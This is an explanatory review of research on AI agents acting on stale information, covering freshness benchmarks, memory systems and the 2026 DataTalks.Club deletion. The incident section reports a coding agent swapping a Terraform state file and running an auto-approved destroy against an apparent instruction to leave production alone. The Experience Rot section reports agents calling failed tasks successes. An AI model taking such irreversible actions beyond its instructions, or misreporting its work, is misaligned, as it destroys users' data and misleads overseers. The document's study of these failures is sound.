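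That comparison holds only when the tool call just reads information. In some TicToc scenarios, the user repeats a request that has already succeeded, such as a flight booking. The agent may call a tool to check the existing booking or to make a second one, and TicToc scores both as a tool call. A firm that wants its agent to check freely should therefore separate the tools that read from those that spend money.

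The votes may depend on how researchers collect them. In the 2025 version, which had 725 conversations, at least five of six voters agreed on 1,147 look-again samples and 232 answer-directly samples. The newer version keeps nearly all the original scenarios and has more than twice as many conversations, yet it has slightly fewer look-again samples. The most likely explanation is the change in voters and voting scale. Agreement within the newer group was high (0.857 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but that doesn't show that another group would vote the same way.

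Removing samples with unclear votes cut the dataset by 46%. The models' low scores are more striking because people found the remaining cases easy. But the removal also means TicToc provides little evidence about close calls, where the right choice would often depend on how bad a mistake would be.

*ChurnBench* (2026) instead measures outcomes, counting a freshness error when an answer is wrong now but was right when the agent fetched the data behind it. Suppose the wholesaler's agent reads at eight in the morning that three pumps are in stock, and by six in the evening there are none. If it still reports three at six, it has made a freshness error. If it reports seven, which was wrong at both times, it has made a reasoning error. TicToc can't make this distinction because nothing in its scenarios changes during the gap. A test for purchasing agents could also weight each freshness error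 by the money it lost.

### The cost of needless checks

Over-checking can lower accuracy as well as add fees and delays. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) gave school-level arithmetic problems to six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. On problems that the models usually solved unaided, access to tools lowered average accuracy from 93% to 86%. On the hard problems, it raised accuracy from 16% to 46%. The models used tools almost as often on the easy problems (0.53 calls per problem) as on the hard ones (0.58).

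Zeng and colleagues attribute the loss on easy problems to the extra text that tools add, which can interfere with a model's reasoning. Part of the loss is probably a statistical artefact. They classed a problem as easy if the model got it right in at least half of eight attempts without tools, then used the same attempts as the baseline. Some problems will have entered the easy group through luck, and accuracy on those would tend to fall on any new set of attempts. The same effect would exaggerate the gain on hard problems.

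Their explanation for the overuse is more convincing. Developers often train a model by rewarding correct final answers, no matter how many tool calls the model makes. With such rewards, the number of calls rose by as much as 65% during training. When the researchers also rewarded efficiency, calls fell by 67% in a smaller model and 61% in a larger one, with no loss of accuracy.

Telling a model to use fewer tools is less effective because the model also skips calls it needs. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. They then told several models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly. Qwen3-4B lost 17 percentage points of accuracy on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones for each one-call reduction in its average number of calls per task.

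A simple classifier did much better at predicting when a tool was necessary. It read the model's internal activity before the model began its answer, and it was right on 85% to 89% of new tasks. The researchers used its prediction to choose an opening sentence for the model's reply, saying whether it needed a tool. This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. The tasks tested whether a model could manage without a tool, and none involved an old reading. A similar classifier for stale data would need training on cases where the same reading is usable after a minute and useless after a day.

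An agent may also keep checking a source that can't help it. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 tries to answer a question with a search tool that has stopped working. It calls every result irrelevant but keeps searching until its budget runs out, and most of the agents in the study behave similarly. Giving up after one bad result would also be a mistake, since a reworded query might succeed or the source might recover. The study therefore recommends counting consecutive useless results and resetting the count after a useful one.

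### Agents from 2026

The models tested in TicToc date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since replaced most of them. Tests of newer models use different tasks, so they can't show directly how much better those models would score on TicToc, but they show which parts of the problem remain.

Agents with a clock now have little trouble measuring time. *your agents are not time aware*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports experiments with coding agents built on models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked how long they had been working, agents with a tool that returned the elapsed time were nearly always right. Agents with their ordinary tools were off by only a few percent, often because they found timestamps in their own records. The errors grew much larger when the researchers took away the tools and removed every mention of time.

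Using the time is harder. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, gave models a conversation in which a user had booked an appointment, such as a medical check-up on May 6. The user returned on June 5 and asked how to plan the evening. To answer well, a model had to recognise that the date had passed and that nobody had recorded whether the user attended. The models could consult a clock, and the four that showed their reasoning consulted it in 94% of cases when the question gave no date, against 18% when it did. Their clock use was far more selective than the tool use in TicToc.

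Two of the four usually told the user to prepare for the appointment anyway. The last column of the table also includes tests in which the researchers supplied the date or the clock reading.

| Model | Checked the clock | Checked, but treated the event as upcoming | Reasoned that the date had passed, but treated the event as upcoming |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27 of 28 | 20 of 24 | 58 of 87 |
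| Qwen3.5-397B | 25 of 28 | 19 of 23 | 53 of 88 |
| hy3 | 25 of 28 | 3 of 24 | 5 of 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28 of 28 | 0 of 21 | 0 of 84 |

The older Qwen3 models in TicToc rarely mentioned time in their reasoning. The newer models discussed here nearly always did, but some then ignored it. The error disappeared between two versions of DeepSeek's model, so results for one version are a poor guide to the next.

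Putting the current date in the question reduced such errors from 71 to 28 in 118 matched pairs of responses. A note stating that the appointment date had passed reduced them from 73 to zero in 123 pairs. In TicToc, stating the elapsed time had barely helped. TicToc's models were older, but a note such as "three hours have passed" also leaves the model to judge how fast the information changes, which isn't necessary when the note says the date has passed. For stock levels, software could make that judgement and label a reading as expired.

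The note didn't make every answer correct. Su and colleagues found wording associated with a completed appointment in 54% of the responses produced with the note, although some of those responses may only have raised the possibility. An agent that learns its information is out of date still has to find out what has happened since.

Some agents do this fairly well when they can search for the answer. *Recall or Recheck?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 513 simulated-phone tasks, giving them a memory that stops at an earlier date than the phone's contents. Qwen3.8-Max completed 29% of tasks with no memory, 18% without a tool to search the phone's apps, and 56% with both memory and the search tool. On tasks where newer information on the phone had replaced what was in memory, adding a simple memory system raised its success rate from 60% to 72%. The rate should have fallen if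 the agent had routinely trusted old memories over the phone.

Agents have more trouble when a reading has a fixed expiry time. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on tasks with a simulated clock and items that expire, such as temporary download links. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 78% of attempts. The tasks also required agents to copy long codes exactly, so the failures include copying errors as well as timing errors. GPT-5.1 then retried 42 failed attempts, succeeding in 8 when told what kind of mistake it had made and in 6 without a hint, a difference that could be chance. The hints didn't help with timing failures. For those, the paper suggests expiry times that software can read and enforce.

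### Keeping time outside the prompt

A timestamp in the prompt is ordinary text. A user can contradict it, and a long conversation can bury it. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, tested a way to give a model the elapsed time without writing it down. A trusted clock supplies the number of seconds since some event, such as the last database query. The system converts that number into 31 values, which represent it on scales from seconds to weeks, and uses them to adjust the model's internal activity at 35 points. At each point it replaces the activity *h* with

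*h* + *α*(*γh* + *β*)

where *γ* and *β* depend on the elapsed time, and *α* is a learned setting that controls the strength of the adjustment. The researchers trained only these additions and a small set of adapters, leaving the original weights of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, unchanged.

The model had to choose one of four actions. For example, if a saved result was valid for an hour according to the prompt, the right choice was to reuse or refresh it, depending on the hidden time.

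| Version of the model | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Untrained, no time given | 37.3% |
| Untrained, time in the prompt | 37.4% |
| Trained on hidden time, hidden time set to zero | 55.1% |
| Trained on hidden time | 93.1% |
| Trained on time in the prompt | 98.9% |

The untrained model gained almost nothing from having the time in the prompt, much like the smaller models in TicToc. Training did improve the model, and more so when the prompt included the time. The version trained with the time hidden also did poorly at deciding whether a usage limit had reset, a kind of task it had been trained on only in combination with others. It chose correctly in just 51% of these cases.

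The hidden channel's advantage is that text in the conversation can't easily override it. When the prompt gave a wrong time, the model chose the action that fitted the hidden time in 91% of cases. But when the researchers replaced the hidden time with one from another example, accuracy fell to 33%, and most of the model's choices fitted the wrong time. A faulty clock could therefore make such an agent reuse stale data with no visible sign of the cause.

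Siavoshian and colleagues recommend ordinary code for simple expiry rules, and a program applying their rules got every case right. The wholesaler's software can likewise discard any stock reading older than a set limit, with a shorter limit for larger orders. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) proposes that the software running the agent also record where each tool reading came from and update the reading when it detects a change in the source, so the model doesn't have to estimate the reading's age. This works only for sources that report their changes, which a supplier's website may not do.

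## Overturned beliefs: the STALE and STT-Arena tests

An agent can sometimes tell that a memory is out of date without checking its age. Suppose the wholesaler's purchasing agent has a note that a builder will need forty pumps, and the builder then emails to ask who could store some pipework while the site is up for sale. The email doesn't mention pumps, and the note may be only a day old, but anyone who connected the two would ring the builder before ordering.

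*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) tests whether language models notice and act on what it calls implicit conflicts, in which a later observation makes an earlier belief false but does not explicitly negate it. A belief here is just something an agent's records support.

### A leg cast and a bicycle commute

In one of the paper's examples, a user tells an assistant about a daily ten-mile bike ride to the office. Later the user complains that a leg cast has to stay on for at least six more weeks. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but the user is clearly not riding to work.

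The paper's example covers only the commute. An assistant that has worked with the user for months may hold other beliefs, and the cast affects them differently.

| Possible stored belief | Status after the message about the cast |
|---|---|
| The user cycles to work | False for now |
| The user leaves home early enough for a ten-mile ride | Unsupported, because it depends on the cycling |
| The user's bike needs frequent servicing | Unsupported, because it depends on the daily use |
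| The user plays basketball at weekends | False for now, because of the cast itself |
| The user works at the office | Still supported |
| The user owns a bike and enjoys riding it | Still supported |

The cast rules out cycling, but the assistant can't tell from it whether the user now takes a taxi, gets a lift from a colleague or works from home. The assistant therefore needs a way to record that the old answer is unsafe and the new one unknown. It also shouldn't delete the old belief, since the user may start cycling again when the cast comes off.

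Chao and colleagues call this a propagated conflict, because a change in one thing (the user's health) overturns a belief about another (the commute). In a co-referential conflict, both statements concern the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland.

### Three questions about each change

STALE has 400 scenarios, half of each type. Language models wrote the statements and the conversations around them, and the researchers reviewed every scenario. They then mixed the two key conversations with others on unrelated subjects to produce histories of 50 sessions and about 150,000 tokens.

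Each scenario comes with three questions, for a total of 1,200, and the model answers each one separately:

- **Noticing the change.** Does the user still commute by bike? The model passes if it recognises that this may no longer be true.
- **Rejecting a false premise.** Since the user enjoys the ride, can the model recommend a new scenic cycling route to work? The model passes if it challenges the premise or takes the cast into account.
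- **Acting unprompted.** The user has to attend a meeting at the office tomorrow and asks for the best way to get there. The model passes if its plan allows for the cast, which the question doesn't mention.

Another language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 95.8% of 240 responses. In seven of the ten disagreements, it marked a good answer to the third question as a failure, so the scores for acting may be slightly too low. The table averages scores across the two types of conflict. LightMem and CUPMEM are memory systems, which store extracts from past conversations and retrieve relevant ones for the model.

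| System | Noticing | Rejecting the premise | Acting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 22% | 63% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59% | 4% | 31% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22% | 2% | 23% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 0% | 6% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37% | 1% | 16% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 90% | 77% | 38% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2%, the best result for a model without a memory system. Nearly every system found propagated conflicts harder to detect than co-referential ones. Gemini detected 92% of the co-referential conflicts and 69% of the propagated ones, while GPT-5.4 detected 35% and 9%.

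Nearly every system failed the premise questions. STALE words these questions as if the person asking had missed the news. This may look artificial when the user has a leg cast and is unlikely to ask for a cycling route, but people in a firm miss news all the time. A colleague who hasn't read the builder's email could easily tell the purchasing agent to go ahead with the forty pumps.

Some of the expected answers are debatable. In one example, a user who had settled into life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The expected answer is that the belief about Portland is overturned, but the user could be on holiday. This ambiguity excuses few failures on the first question, where the model only has to say that the belief may be out of date. It matters more on the third, where the model has to commit to a plan.

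### Finding the new fact and using it

Most of LightMem's failures came after it had retrieved the new evidence. It found that evidence for 78% of the questions about noticing and those with a false premise, and for 68% of those about acting. When it had the evidence, it still failed 56% of the questions about noticing, 99% of those with a false premise and 79% of those about acting. In one case, a user had moved from Seattle to Austin. The system correctly answered that the user had moved when asked whether they still lived in Seattle, but it supplied neighbourhood resources in Seattle when asked for them.

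Part of the problem arises when LightMem stores the new evidence. In 60.5% of cases, the three entries it retrieved for comparison included the old memory, but it flagged only 3.3% of those old memories as needing an update. Both versions then stayed in the store, and the wording of a question could determine which one ranked higher.

Something similar may happen inside models that read the whole history. Chao and colleagues measured attention in two Qwen models, meaning how strongly a model draws on one passage while processing another. The models drew clearly on both the old and the new conversation when processing the question, but when processing the new conversation they drew on the old one hardly more than on unrelated text. This suggests that the models don't reconcile the two conversations until they are asked a question, although attention is only indirect evidence of how a model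 reaches its answer.

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, isolated the harm that an outdated fact does when a model is also shown the new one. They gave two models four numbered statements at a time and told them that higher numbers were newer. When the statements were the new fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated fact, Qwen2.5-7B got only 33 right and Qwen3-14B got 65. In every new error, the model gave the outdated answer. But the "new" facts were invented (one names Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*), so the models' training may have favoured the old ones. Models might make fewer errors with real updates.

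The models in STALE date from early 2026 or before. In September 2026, *TRACE* (2026) reported results for a Gemini model with several memory methods on propagated conflicts. On two groups of 64 scenarios, a method labelled "Static" scored 78% and 70%, and the paper's own method scored 91% and 90%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had averaged 46% on this type of conflict without a memory system. This suggests that a good memory system helps a strong model a lot, but it doesn't show how well a newer model would do without one.

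### When the world changes during the task

In STALE, all the events happen before the model answers. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 227 tasks in which the world changes while they work. Each task has a small simulated environment, tools for reading and altering it, and a hidden trigger that makes the original plan fail. The triggers cover nine kinds of change, some involving time (a hotel booking expires during planning), some involving place (a warehouse goes into lockdown), and some involving both (an outage at a central hub disrupts regional stock). In 30 of the tasks, the change makes success impossible, and the agent should recognise this and tell the user.

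In one example, the agent must send insulin to a clinic. After the van leaves, the clinic shortens its hours because of an emergency, which moves the delivery deadline from 5 p.m. to 10 a.m. The agent can discover this by looking up the clinic's hours again. It then has to cancel the first delivery, assign a faster vehicle, plan a direct route and register the delivery before 10 a.m. The published design of this example has the clinic closing at noon in one place and at 10 a.m. in another. Any such inconsistencies that survived human review of the final tasks would lower every model's score.

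| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Impossible | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 42% | 31% | 24% | 52% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | 30% | 24% | 52% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% | 30% | 21% | 52% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% | 28% | 16% | 63% | 32.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18% | 9% | 3% | 10% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-4B after training (STT-Agent-4B) | 29% | 20% | 14% | 64% | 27.2% |

GPT-5.4 did slightly better than Gemini 3.1 Pro here, though Gemini scored more than three times as high on STALE. The two tests evidently measure different skills, and a good score on one is a weak predictor of a good score on the other. Newer versions don't always score higher either, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached only 26.3%, below V3.2.

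Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed attempts and found three recurring patterns of failure. Many agents kept acting on the old state. One kept retrying a blocked route without checking what had changed. Other agents saw that something had gone wrong but misread the cause. One mistook a regulatory restriction for a technical fault and tried to recover from the wrong problem. Agents also adapted and then stopped without verifying the result. One moved resources to cover a shortage but never checked whether they were enough. A freshness check would directly address the first pattern, but it would do less for an agent that misunderstands what the check returns.

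The researchers then tried to train these habits away. They had a language model edit 2,212 example solutions so that the agent in each one diagnosed failures, refreshed its information and verified the outcome. Training Qwen3-4B on the edited examples, followed by reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward), raised its score from 10.6% to 27.2%. All five closed models in the paper's results scored higher, although the abstract describes the trained model as outperforming frontier models. Much of the gain came from recognising impossible tasks. On tasks that could still succeed, training raised the score from about 11% to 21%, compared with 33% for Claude 4.6 Opus. Editing the examples mainly reduced the number of tool calls. Before the reinforcement learning, a version trained on unedited examples scored 23.1% with 33 tool calls per task, and the version trained on edited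 ones scored 25.1% with 15.

### When experience is worse than none

An agent that has done a task before may be more likely to keep acting on the old state. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this in November 2026 with six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash. An agent first completed a task with a simulated calendar, task list or mail service. The researchers then changed one detail of how the service worked and gave the agent another task of the same kind.

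In one case, the name of the calendar's "attendees" field changed to "guests". The calendar still accepted requests that used the old name, but stored the event without any participants. Agents new to the task mostly used the right field, but experienced agents often copied their earlier request and told the user that the meeting was arranged.

| Documentation | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
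|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |
| Gives the range of a value but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |

The 49% comes from tests in which the tool definition the agent saw listed the new field or value. Experienced agents searched the documentation before their first write in at most 6% of runs. One agent noticed that a field was missing from the current definition and used it anyway, reasoning that "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." With complete documentation, agents reported 347 of their 348 failures as successes. Success after a change fell with more practice, from 46% with one earlier task to 33% with three and 26% with ten.

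When documentation is incomplete, experience still helps on average unless the chance that the tool has changed exceeds about 48%. It raises success from 63% to 100% if the tool is unchanged and lowers it to 23% if the tool has changed. When documentation is complete, agents without experience already succeed nearly every time, so a much smaller chance of a change makes experience harmful on average.

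A notice that the service had been updated raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation lowered it to 29%, because agents followed it in the earlier task and ignored it in the later one. Placing the same instruction next to the request raised success to 99% when the documentation contained the answer, but only to 25% when it didn't. Telling agents to read back what the service had stored and correct any mistake worked in both settings, with success rates of 91% and 69%. This took 6.5 and 10.6 model calls per task, compared with about three for an agent whose experience was still valid.

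Reading an entry back after writing it works for a calendar, where the agent can correct a mistake. That check comes too late for an order of forty pumps that the supplier won't take back. For a commitment like that, the agent would need the supplier's system to show a draft of the order before accepting it.

Xu and colleagues also found that agents behave better when researchers write their history. When that history included a scripted task with a read-back step, agents succeeded 88% of the time after a change, because they copied the step. Tests that use such histories could therefore make agents look more careful than they are.

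### Retiring a memory and what depends on it

CUPMEM, the memory system that Chao and colleagues built, reviews old memories when new evidence arrives rather than when a question is asked. A language model checks memories from related areas of the user's life, so a change in health prompts it to review what it has stored about the commute. It can keep an old memory, replace it, mark it as stale, or record that the current state is unknown. Answers can then use only memories that are still active.

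With GPT-4o-mini, this raised the STALE score from 8.7% to 68.0%. It cost about $0.37 per scenario, against $0.02 for LightMem, and it depends on a list of categories that its designers fixed in advance. The system detected 90% of the changes but acted on only 38%.

*When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) addresses that gap by checking a draft answer. Its system lists what the draft and the question assume about the user, compares each assumption with dated memories, and rewrites the answer if one is stale. The paper also notes that this check can miss stale beliefs when a request is open-ended, because the draft may depend on an old belief without stating it. For example, a plan might have the user leave home at 7:30 without mentioning the bike that this time assumes.

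*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stores the dependencies between memories. Suppose an agent records that a hotel has rooms on January 10, recommends the hotel on that basis, and builds a travel plan on the recommendation. When the agent learns that the hotel is sold out, PACMI marks the record as superseded, the recommendation as needing verification and the plan as historical. A similar memory that doesn't depend on the record stays active. The idea goes back to the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s, programs that stored the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew it when a reason failed. PACMI also keeps the old text, which proved important for answering questions about the past. A rival method that rewrote memories in place answered only 42% of those questions correctly.

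On 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best alternative made 29. PACMI used 400 extra model calls and the alternative used 100, so avoiding each error took about twelve more calls. That would be worthwhile for a $5,000 order but not for restaurant recommendations.

The experiment doesn't show that tracking dependencies produced the gain. When the researchers switched off the step that passes a change along the links, errors rose only from 3 to 11, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.057). When they removed a separate check for outdated premises in the question, the system got half of the 100 premise questions wrong. Each case had only six older memories, so the model usually received the new evidence and the affected records anyway. The researchers also supplied the links, so PACMI doesn't solve the hard part of STALE, which is working out unaided that a leg cast affects a commute.

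### Letting a rule pick the newest fact

When two records give different values for the same fact, ordinary software can pick the newer one by its date or version number. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, tested this on lists of numbered facts in which a higher number always means a newer version. GPT-4o-mini got 67% of questions right when it answered directly from the retrieved facts. Accuracy rose to 78% when the model instead listed every matching fact and a program picked the one with the highest number.

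Most of the benefit came from finding the candidates before choosing among them, and the rule itself contributed little. When the model chose from its own list, it scored 76%, and on the longest histories the model and the program both scored 82%. On a more natural set of 45 questions about chat histories, the method got 26 right and the direct approach got 29, so the advantage may not extend beyond neatly numbered facts.

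Fixed rules may be more useful for keeping old facts out of the model's input. *MemTxn* (2026) changed only which versions of a fact the model was given. Across five models, this raised F1 scores, which measure overlap with the correct answer, by 17 to 24 points and cut the rate of stale answers by 16 to 38 points. That fits Poikarayil and colleagues' finding that an outdated fact does harm just by being in the input.

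However, the software must recognise that two statements describe the same fact before it can hide or overwrite the old version. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this on 468 real facts that changed over time, such as which team a cyclist rides for. An ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of questions. A program that matched full names and overwrote the older statement put the current version first 97% of the time, but only 17% of the time when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". Approximate name matching raised this to 71%, and applying the same matching to the question raised it to 83%.

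Even perfect name matching would not catch the leg cast, because the message about the cast is not a newer version of the message about the bike. A rule that prefers the newest version can settle many co-referential conflicts, but a propagated conflict has no older and newer versions to compare.

A rule can also leave a conflict undecided. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes software that uses fixed rules, with no model calls, to settle contradictions in a memory that several agents write to. It made 68% fewer wrong overwrites on one test and 45% fewer on another than always keeping the last write, but it decided fewer cases. Leaving a conflict undecided helps a purchasing agent if its software then blocks any order that depends on the disputed fact until somebody confirms that fact.

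## An outdated state file: the DataTalks.Club deletion of 2026

The agents in STT-Arena could damage only a simulation. On February 26, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. The database held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) says that the agent acted "against a stale state file". The file was older than the one it replaced, but the resources it listed still existed, so it is doubtful that staleness caused the deletion.

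### How Terraform keeps track of the cloud

Terraform is HashiCorp's tool for creating, changing and removing cloud resources such as servers, networks and databases. Engineers describe the setup they want in configuration files, and Terraform keeps a state file that links each entry in the configuration to a real resource. In an example from HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, the entry for a server named "foo" points to the machine with the ID i-abcd1234.

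`terraform plan` looks up the objects listed in the state file, compares them with the configuration and lists the changes needed to make them match. `terraform apply` carries out those changes. `terraform destroy` deletes every object listed in the state file.

If the configuration defines a database and six servers, and the state file lists the database and five servers, Terraform will propose one new server. If the state file is missing, Terraform will propose a new database and six new servers, even if all seven are already running, because it looks up only the objects in its state.

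### The evening of February 26

Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (Grigorev, 2026). He was moving a second website to Amazon Web Services (AWS) with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude advised him to keep the new site's infrastructure separate from the course platform's. He put both in one Terraform project anyway to share a private network, which he estimated would save $5 to $10 a month.

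Grigorev had recently changed computers. He thought his state file was in Amazon's online storage, but it was still on the old machine. As he recalled in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Terraform therefore proposed creating about a hundred resources when he expected five or six. Claude Code was running in a mode that skips requests for permission, so it began applying the plan while he was still wondering about the number. He stopped it, but it had already duplicated some existing resources.

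Grigorev asked Claude to identify the duplicates with Amazon's command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder, including its state file, from his old computer and pointed Claude to the archive so it could compare the two sets of resources. He thought the cleanup was already finished. Claude unpacked the archive and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the new state file, which listed the duplicates, with the old one, which listed the live course platform.

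Claude then said it would run `terraform destroy` because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the resources with Amazon's tool. Grigorev thought that made sense and didn't stop it. The command removed the database, the private network, the load balancers and the rest of the platform.

The deletion also removed the automated backups. According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, Amazon deletes these with the database unless the owner chooses to keep them, but it keeps snapshots the owner took manually. Grigorev upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and Amazon's staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account. They restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, and one table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. Amazon's guidance says recovery "might be possible for up to six days" after a deletion, so he had a fair chance of getting the data back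 but no guarantee.

### Six chances to check

| Moment | Possible check | Who could have made it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first plan | List the resources in the state file and find none | Grigorev or Claude |
| When Terraform proposed about a hundred resources | Compare that number with the five or six expected, before applying anything | Grigorev or Claude |
| Before Claude deleted the duplicates | Read the list of resources to delete | Grigorev, if Claude gave him a list |
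| When Claude unpacked the archive | See what the old state file listed, or unpack it in a separate folder | Claude |
| Before `terraform destroy` | Preview the deletions | Grigorev or Claude |
| Any day before the incident | Test a backup, and find out whether backups survive the database | Grigorev |

Claude was better placed than Grigorev to check the state file before `terraform destroy` ran, because it had unpacked the archive and he had no reason to think the file had changed. The problem resembles the propagated conflicts in STALE, where a leg cast invalidates a belief about commuting. Replacing the state file changed what `terraform destroy` would delete, though nothing in the file referred to that command.

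In the interview, Grigorev said he had told Claude not to touch production, to delete only the new resources and to show him the list first. He doesn't mention asking for a list in his written account, and he doesn't say in either account whether he received one.

### Terraform's own protections

By default, `terraform destroy` lists everything it will remove and waits for the user to type "yes". HashiCorp's *Manage resource lifecycle* shows this prompt, which includes the warning "There is no undo." Grigorev's timeline attributes the deletion to an "auto-approve" command, which skips the prompt. Claude could also have run `terraform plan -destroy`, which shows the same deletions without carrying them out, according to HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command*.

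Terraform also has a built-in freshness check. HashiCorp's *State* says that Terraform refreshes the state before any operation by looking up the real objects. Some users with large systems turn this off because each lookup takes hundreds of milliseconds and cloud providers limit the number of requests. HashiCorp's *terraform refresh command* also warns that, with the wrong credentials, Terraform may treat every object as deleted and remove them all from the state. Nothing in Grigorev's accounts suggests that either problem occurred. A refresh before the first plan had nothing to look up, and one before `terraform destroy` would have confirmed that the live database existed.

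Each state file also has a serial, a number that rises with each new version of the state, and a lineage, an ID that stays the same across versions. According to an answer in the forum thread *Importance of 'lineage' in Terraform state file*, the two together distinguish a newer copy of the same state from the state of something else. The file begun on the new computer would have had a different lineage from the production file, so comparing their lineages would have revealed the swap.

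Terraform makes that comparison only at certain moments, such as when a user manually uploads a state file to shared storage (HashiCorp's *State Storage and Locking*) or applies a saved plan (an answer in the thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*). Unpacking an archive over a local file doesn't trigger it. Terraform would have refused to apply a destroy plan that Claude had saved before unpacking the archive, but it would have accepted one saved afterwards. In that case, the database would have survived only if somebody had read the plan's list of resources to destroy.

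HashiCorp recommends keeping the state in shared remote storage, with a lock that prevents two people from changing it at once. The lock would have made no difference, since only one agent was running Terraform. With shared storage, the new computer would have read the existing state, and there would have been no duplicates to clean up. But the live platform and the new site would still have been in one state file, so anyone who later ran `terraform destroy` to remove the new site would have removed both. Claude's advice to keep the projects separate addressed that danger.

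### Was the state file stale?

The old state file was out of date only in that it didn't list the duplicates, which were created later. As a result, `terraform destroy` would probably have left any remaining duplicates in place while deleting the platform that Grigorev wanted to keep. Terraform could find and delete the database because the file described it correctly, not because the file omitted the duplicates.

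The command would have done the same damage if Claude had instead unpacked a current production state that Grigorev had exported a minute earlier. In the rule for when to check, *d* is the chance that a check catches the problem. For a refresh, *d* was zero here, so refreshing would not have been worthwhile however large the potential loss.

Grigorev's knowledge of the folder's contents did go stale. He believed the state file listed only new resources, which was true until Claude unpacked the archive. Rereading the file just before running the command would have revealed the change. A freshness check could therefore have saved the database by identifying which resources the command now covered, but not by confirming that those resources still existed.

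Checking the file's age would have been less reliable. A rule that always keeps the newest version, like those tested for agents' memories, would have rejected the old state file and saved the database, but only because the newer file happened to be the right one for this task.

The same mistake could happen with purchase orders. Suppose the wholesaler's agent places three duplicate orders, lists them in a file and prepares to cancel everything in that file. A colleague then replaces the file with the firm's full order book. If the agent asks each supplier whether the order is still open, every supplier will say yes, and the agent will cancel the whole order book. To prevent this, the agent needs to compare the file with the three orders it meant to cancel.

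Experiments by Kaya and colleagues suggest that acting on the wrong target is common, at least among small models. They gave six small open models tasks on several databases, each with a production area and a staging area for tests. On one database, Valkey, 57 trials under the default settings permanently destroyed protected production data. In 23 of them, the agent issued a command meant to empty the staging area but emptied production instead. The test setup made this mistake easy because every new connection to Valkey opened in the production area. An agent could make it even with current information about the data.

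### Who was at fault

Grigorev wrote, "This incident was my fault." He had let the agent run Terraform commands without reviewing them and had relied on backups he had never fully tested. *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) also blames "improper supervision". It criticises the wide permissions he gave the agent and argues that Claude, like a junior administrator, could not be expected to understand what the second website meant.

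The case against Grigorev is strong. He rejected Claude's advice, turned off the permission requests and saw the command before it ran. But part of his defence of Claude suggests that Claude was at fault. He told Rootly that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state into the working folder and then run `terraform destroy`, because he knows what that does. Claude did both. If he remembers his instructions correctly, it also ignored an explicit order to leave production alone. Grigorev was responsible for the setup, but a competent human assistant with the same instructions would probably have looked at the state file first.

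In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, Nolan (2026) traces the deletion to a setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but Terraform had an accurate record of production by the time Claude ran the command.

Other agents make similar mistakes. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) lists the DataTalks.Club deletion among the failures that motivated the study. The researchers rebuilt 96 reported incidents as offline tests. Agents built on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, but in at most 1% when the researchers removed the reported cause. Of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. In those, the agent carried out its task but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one.

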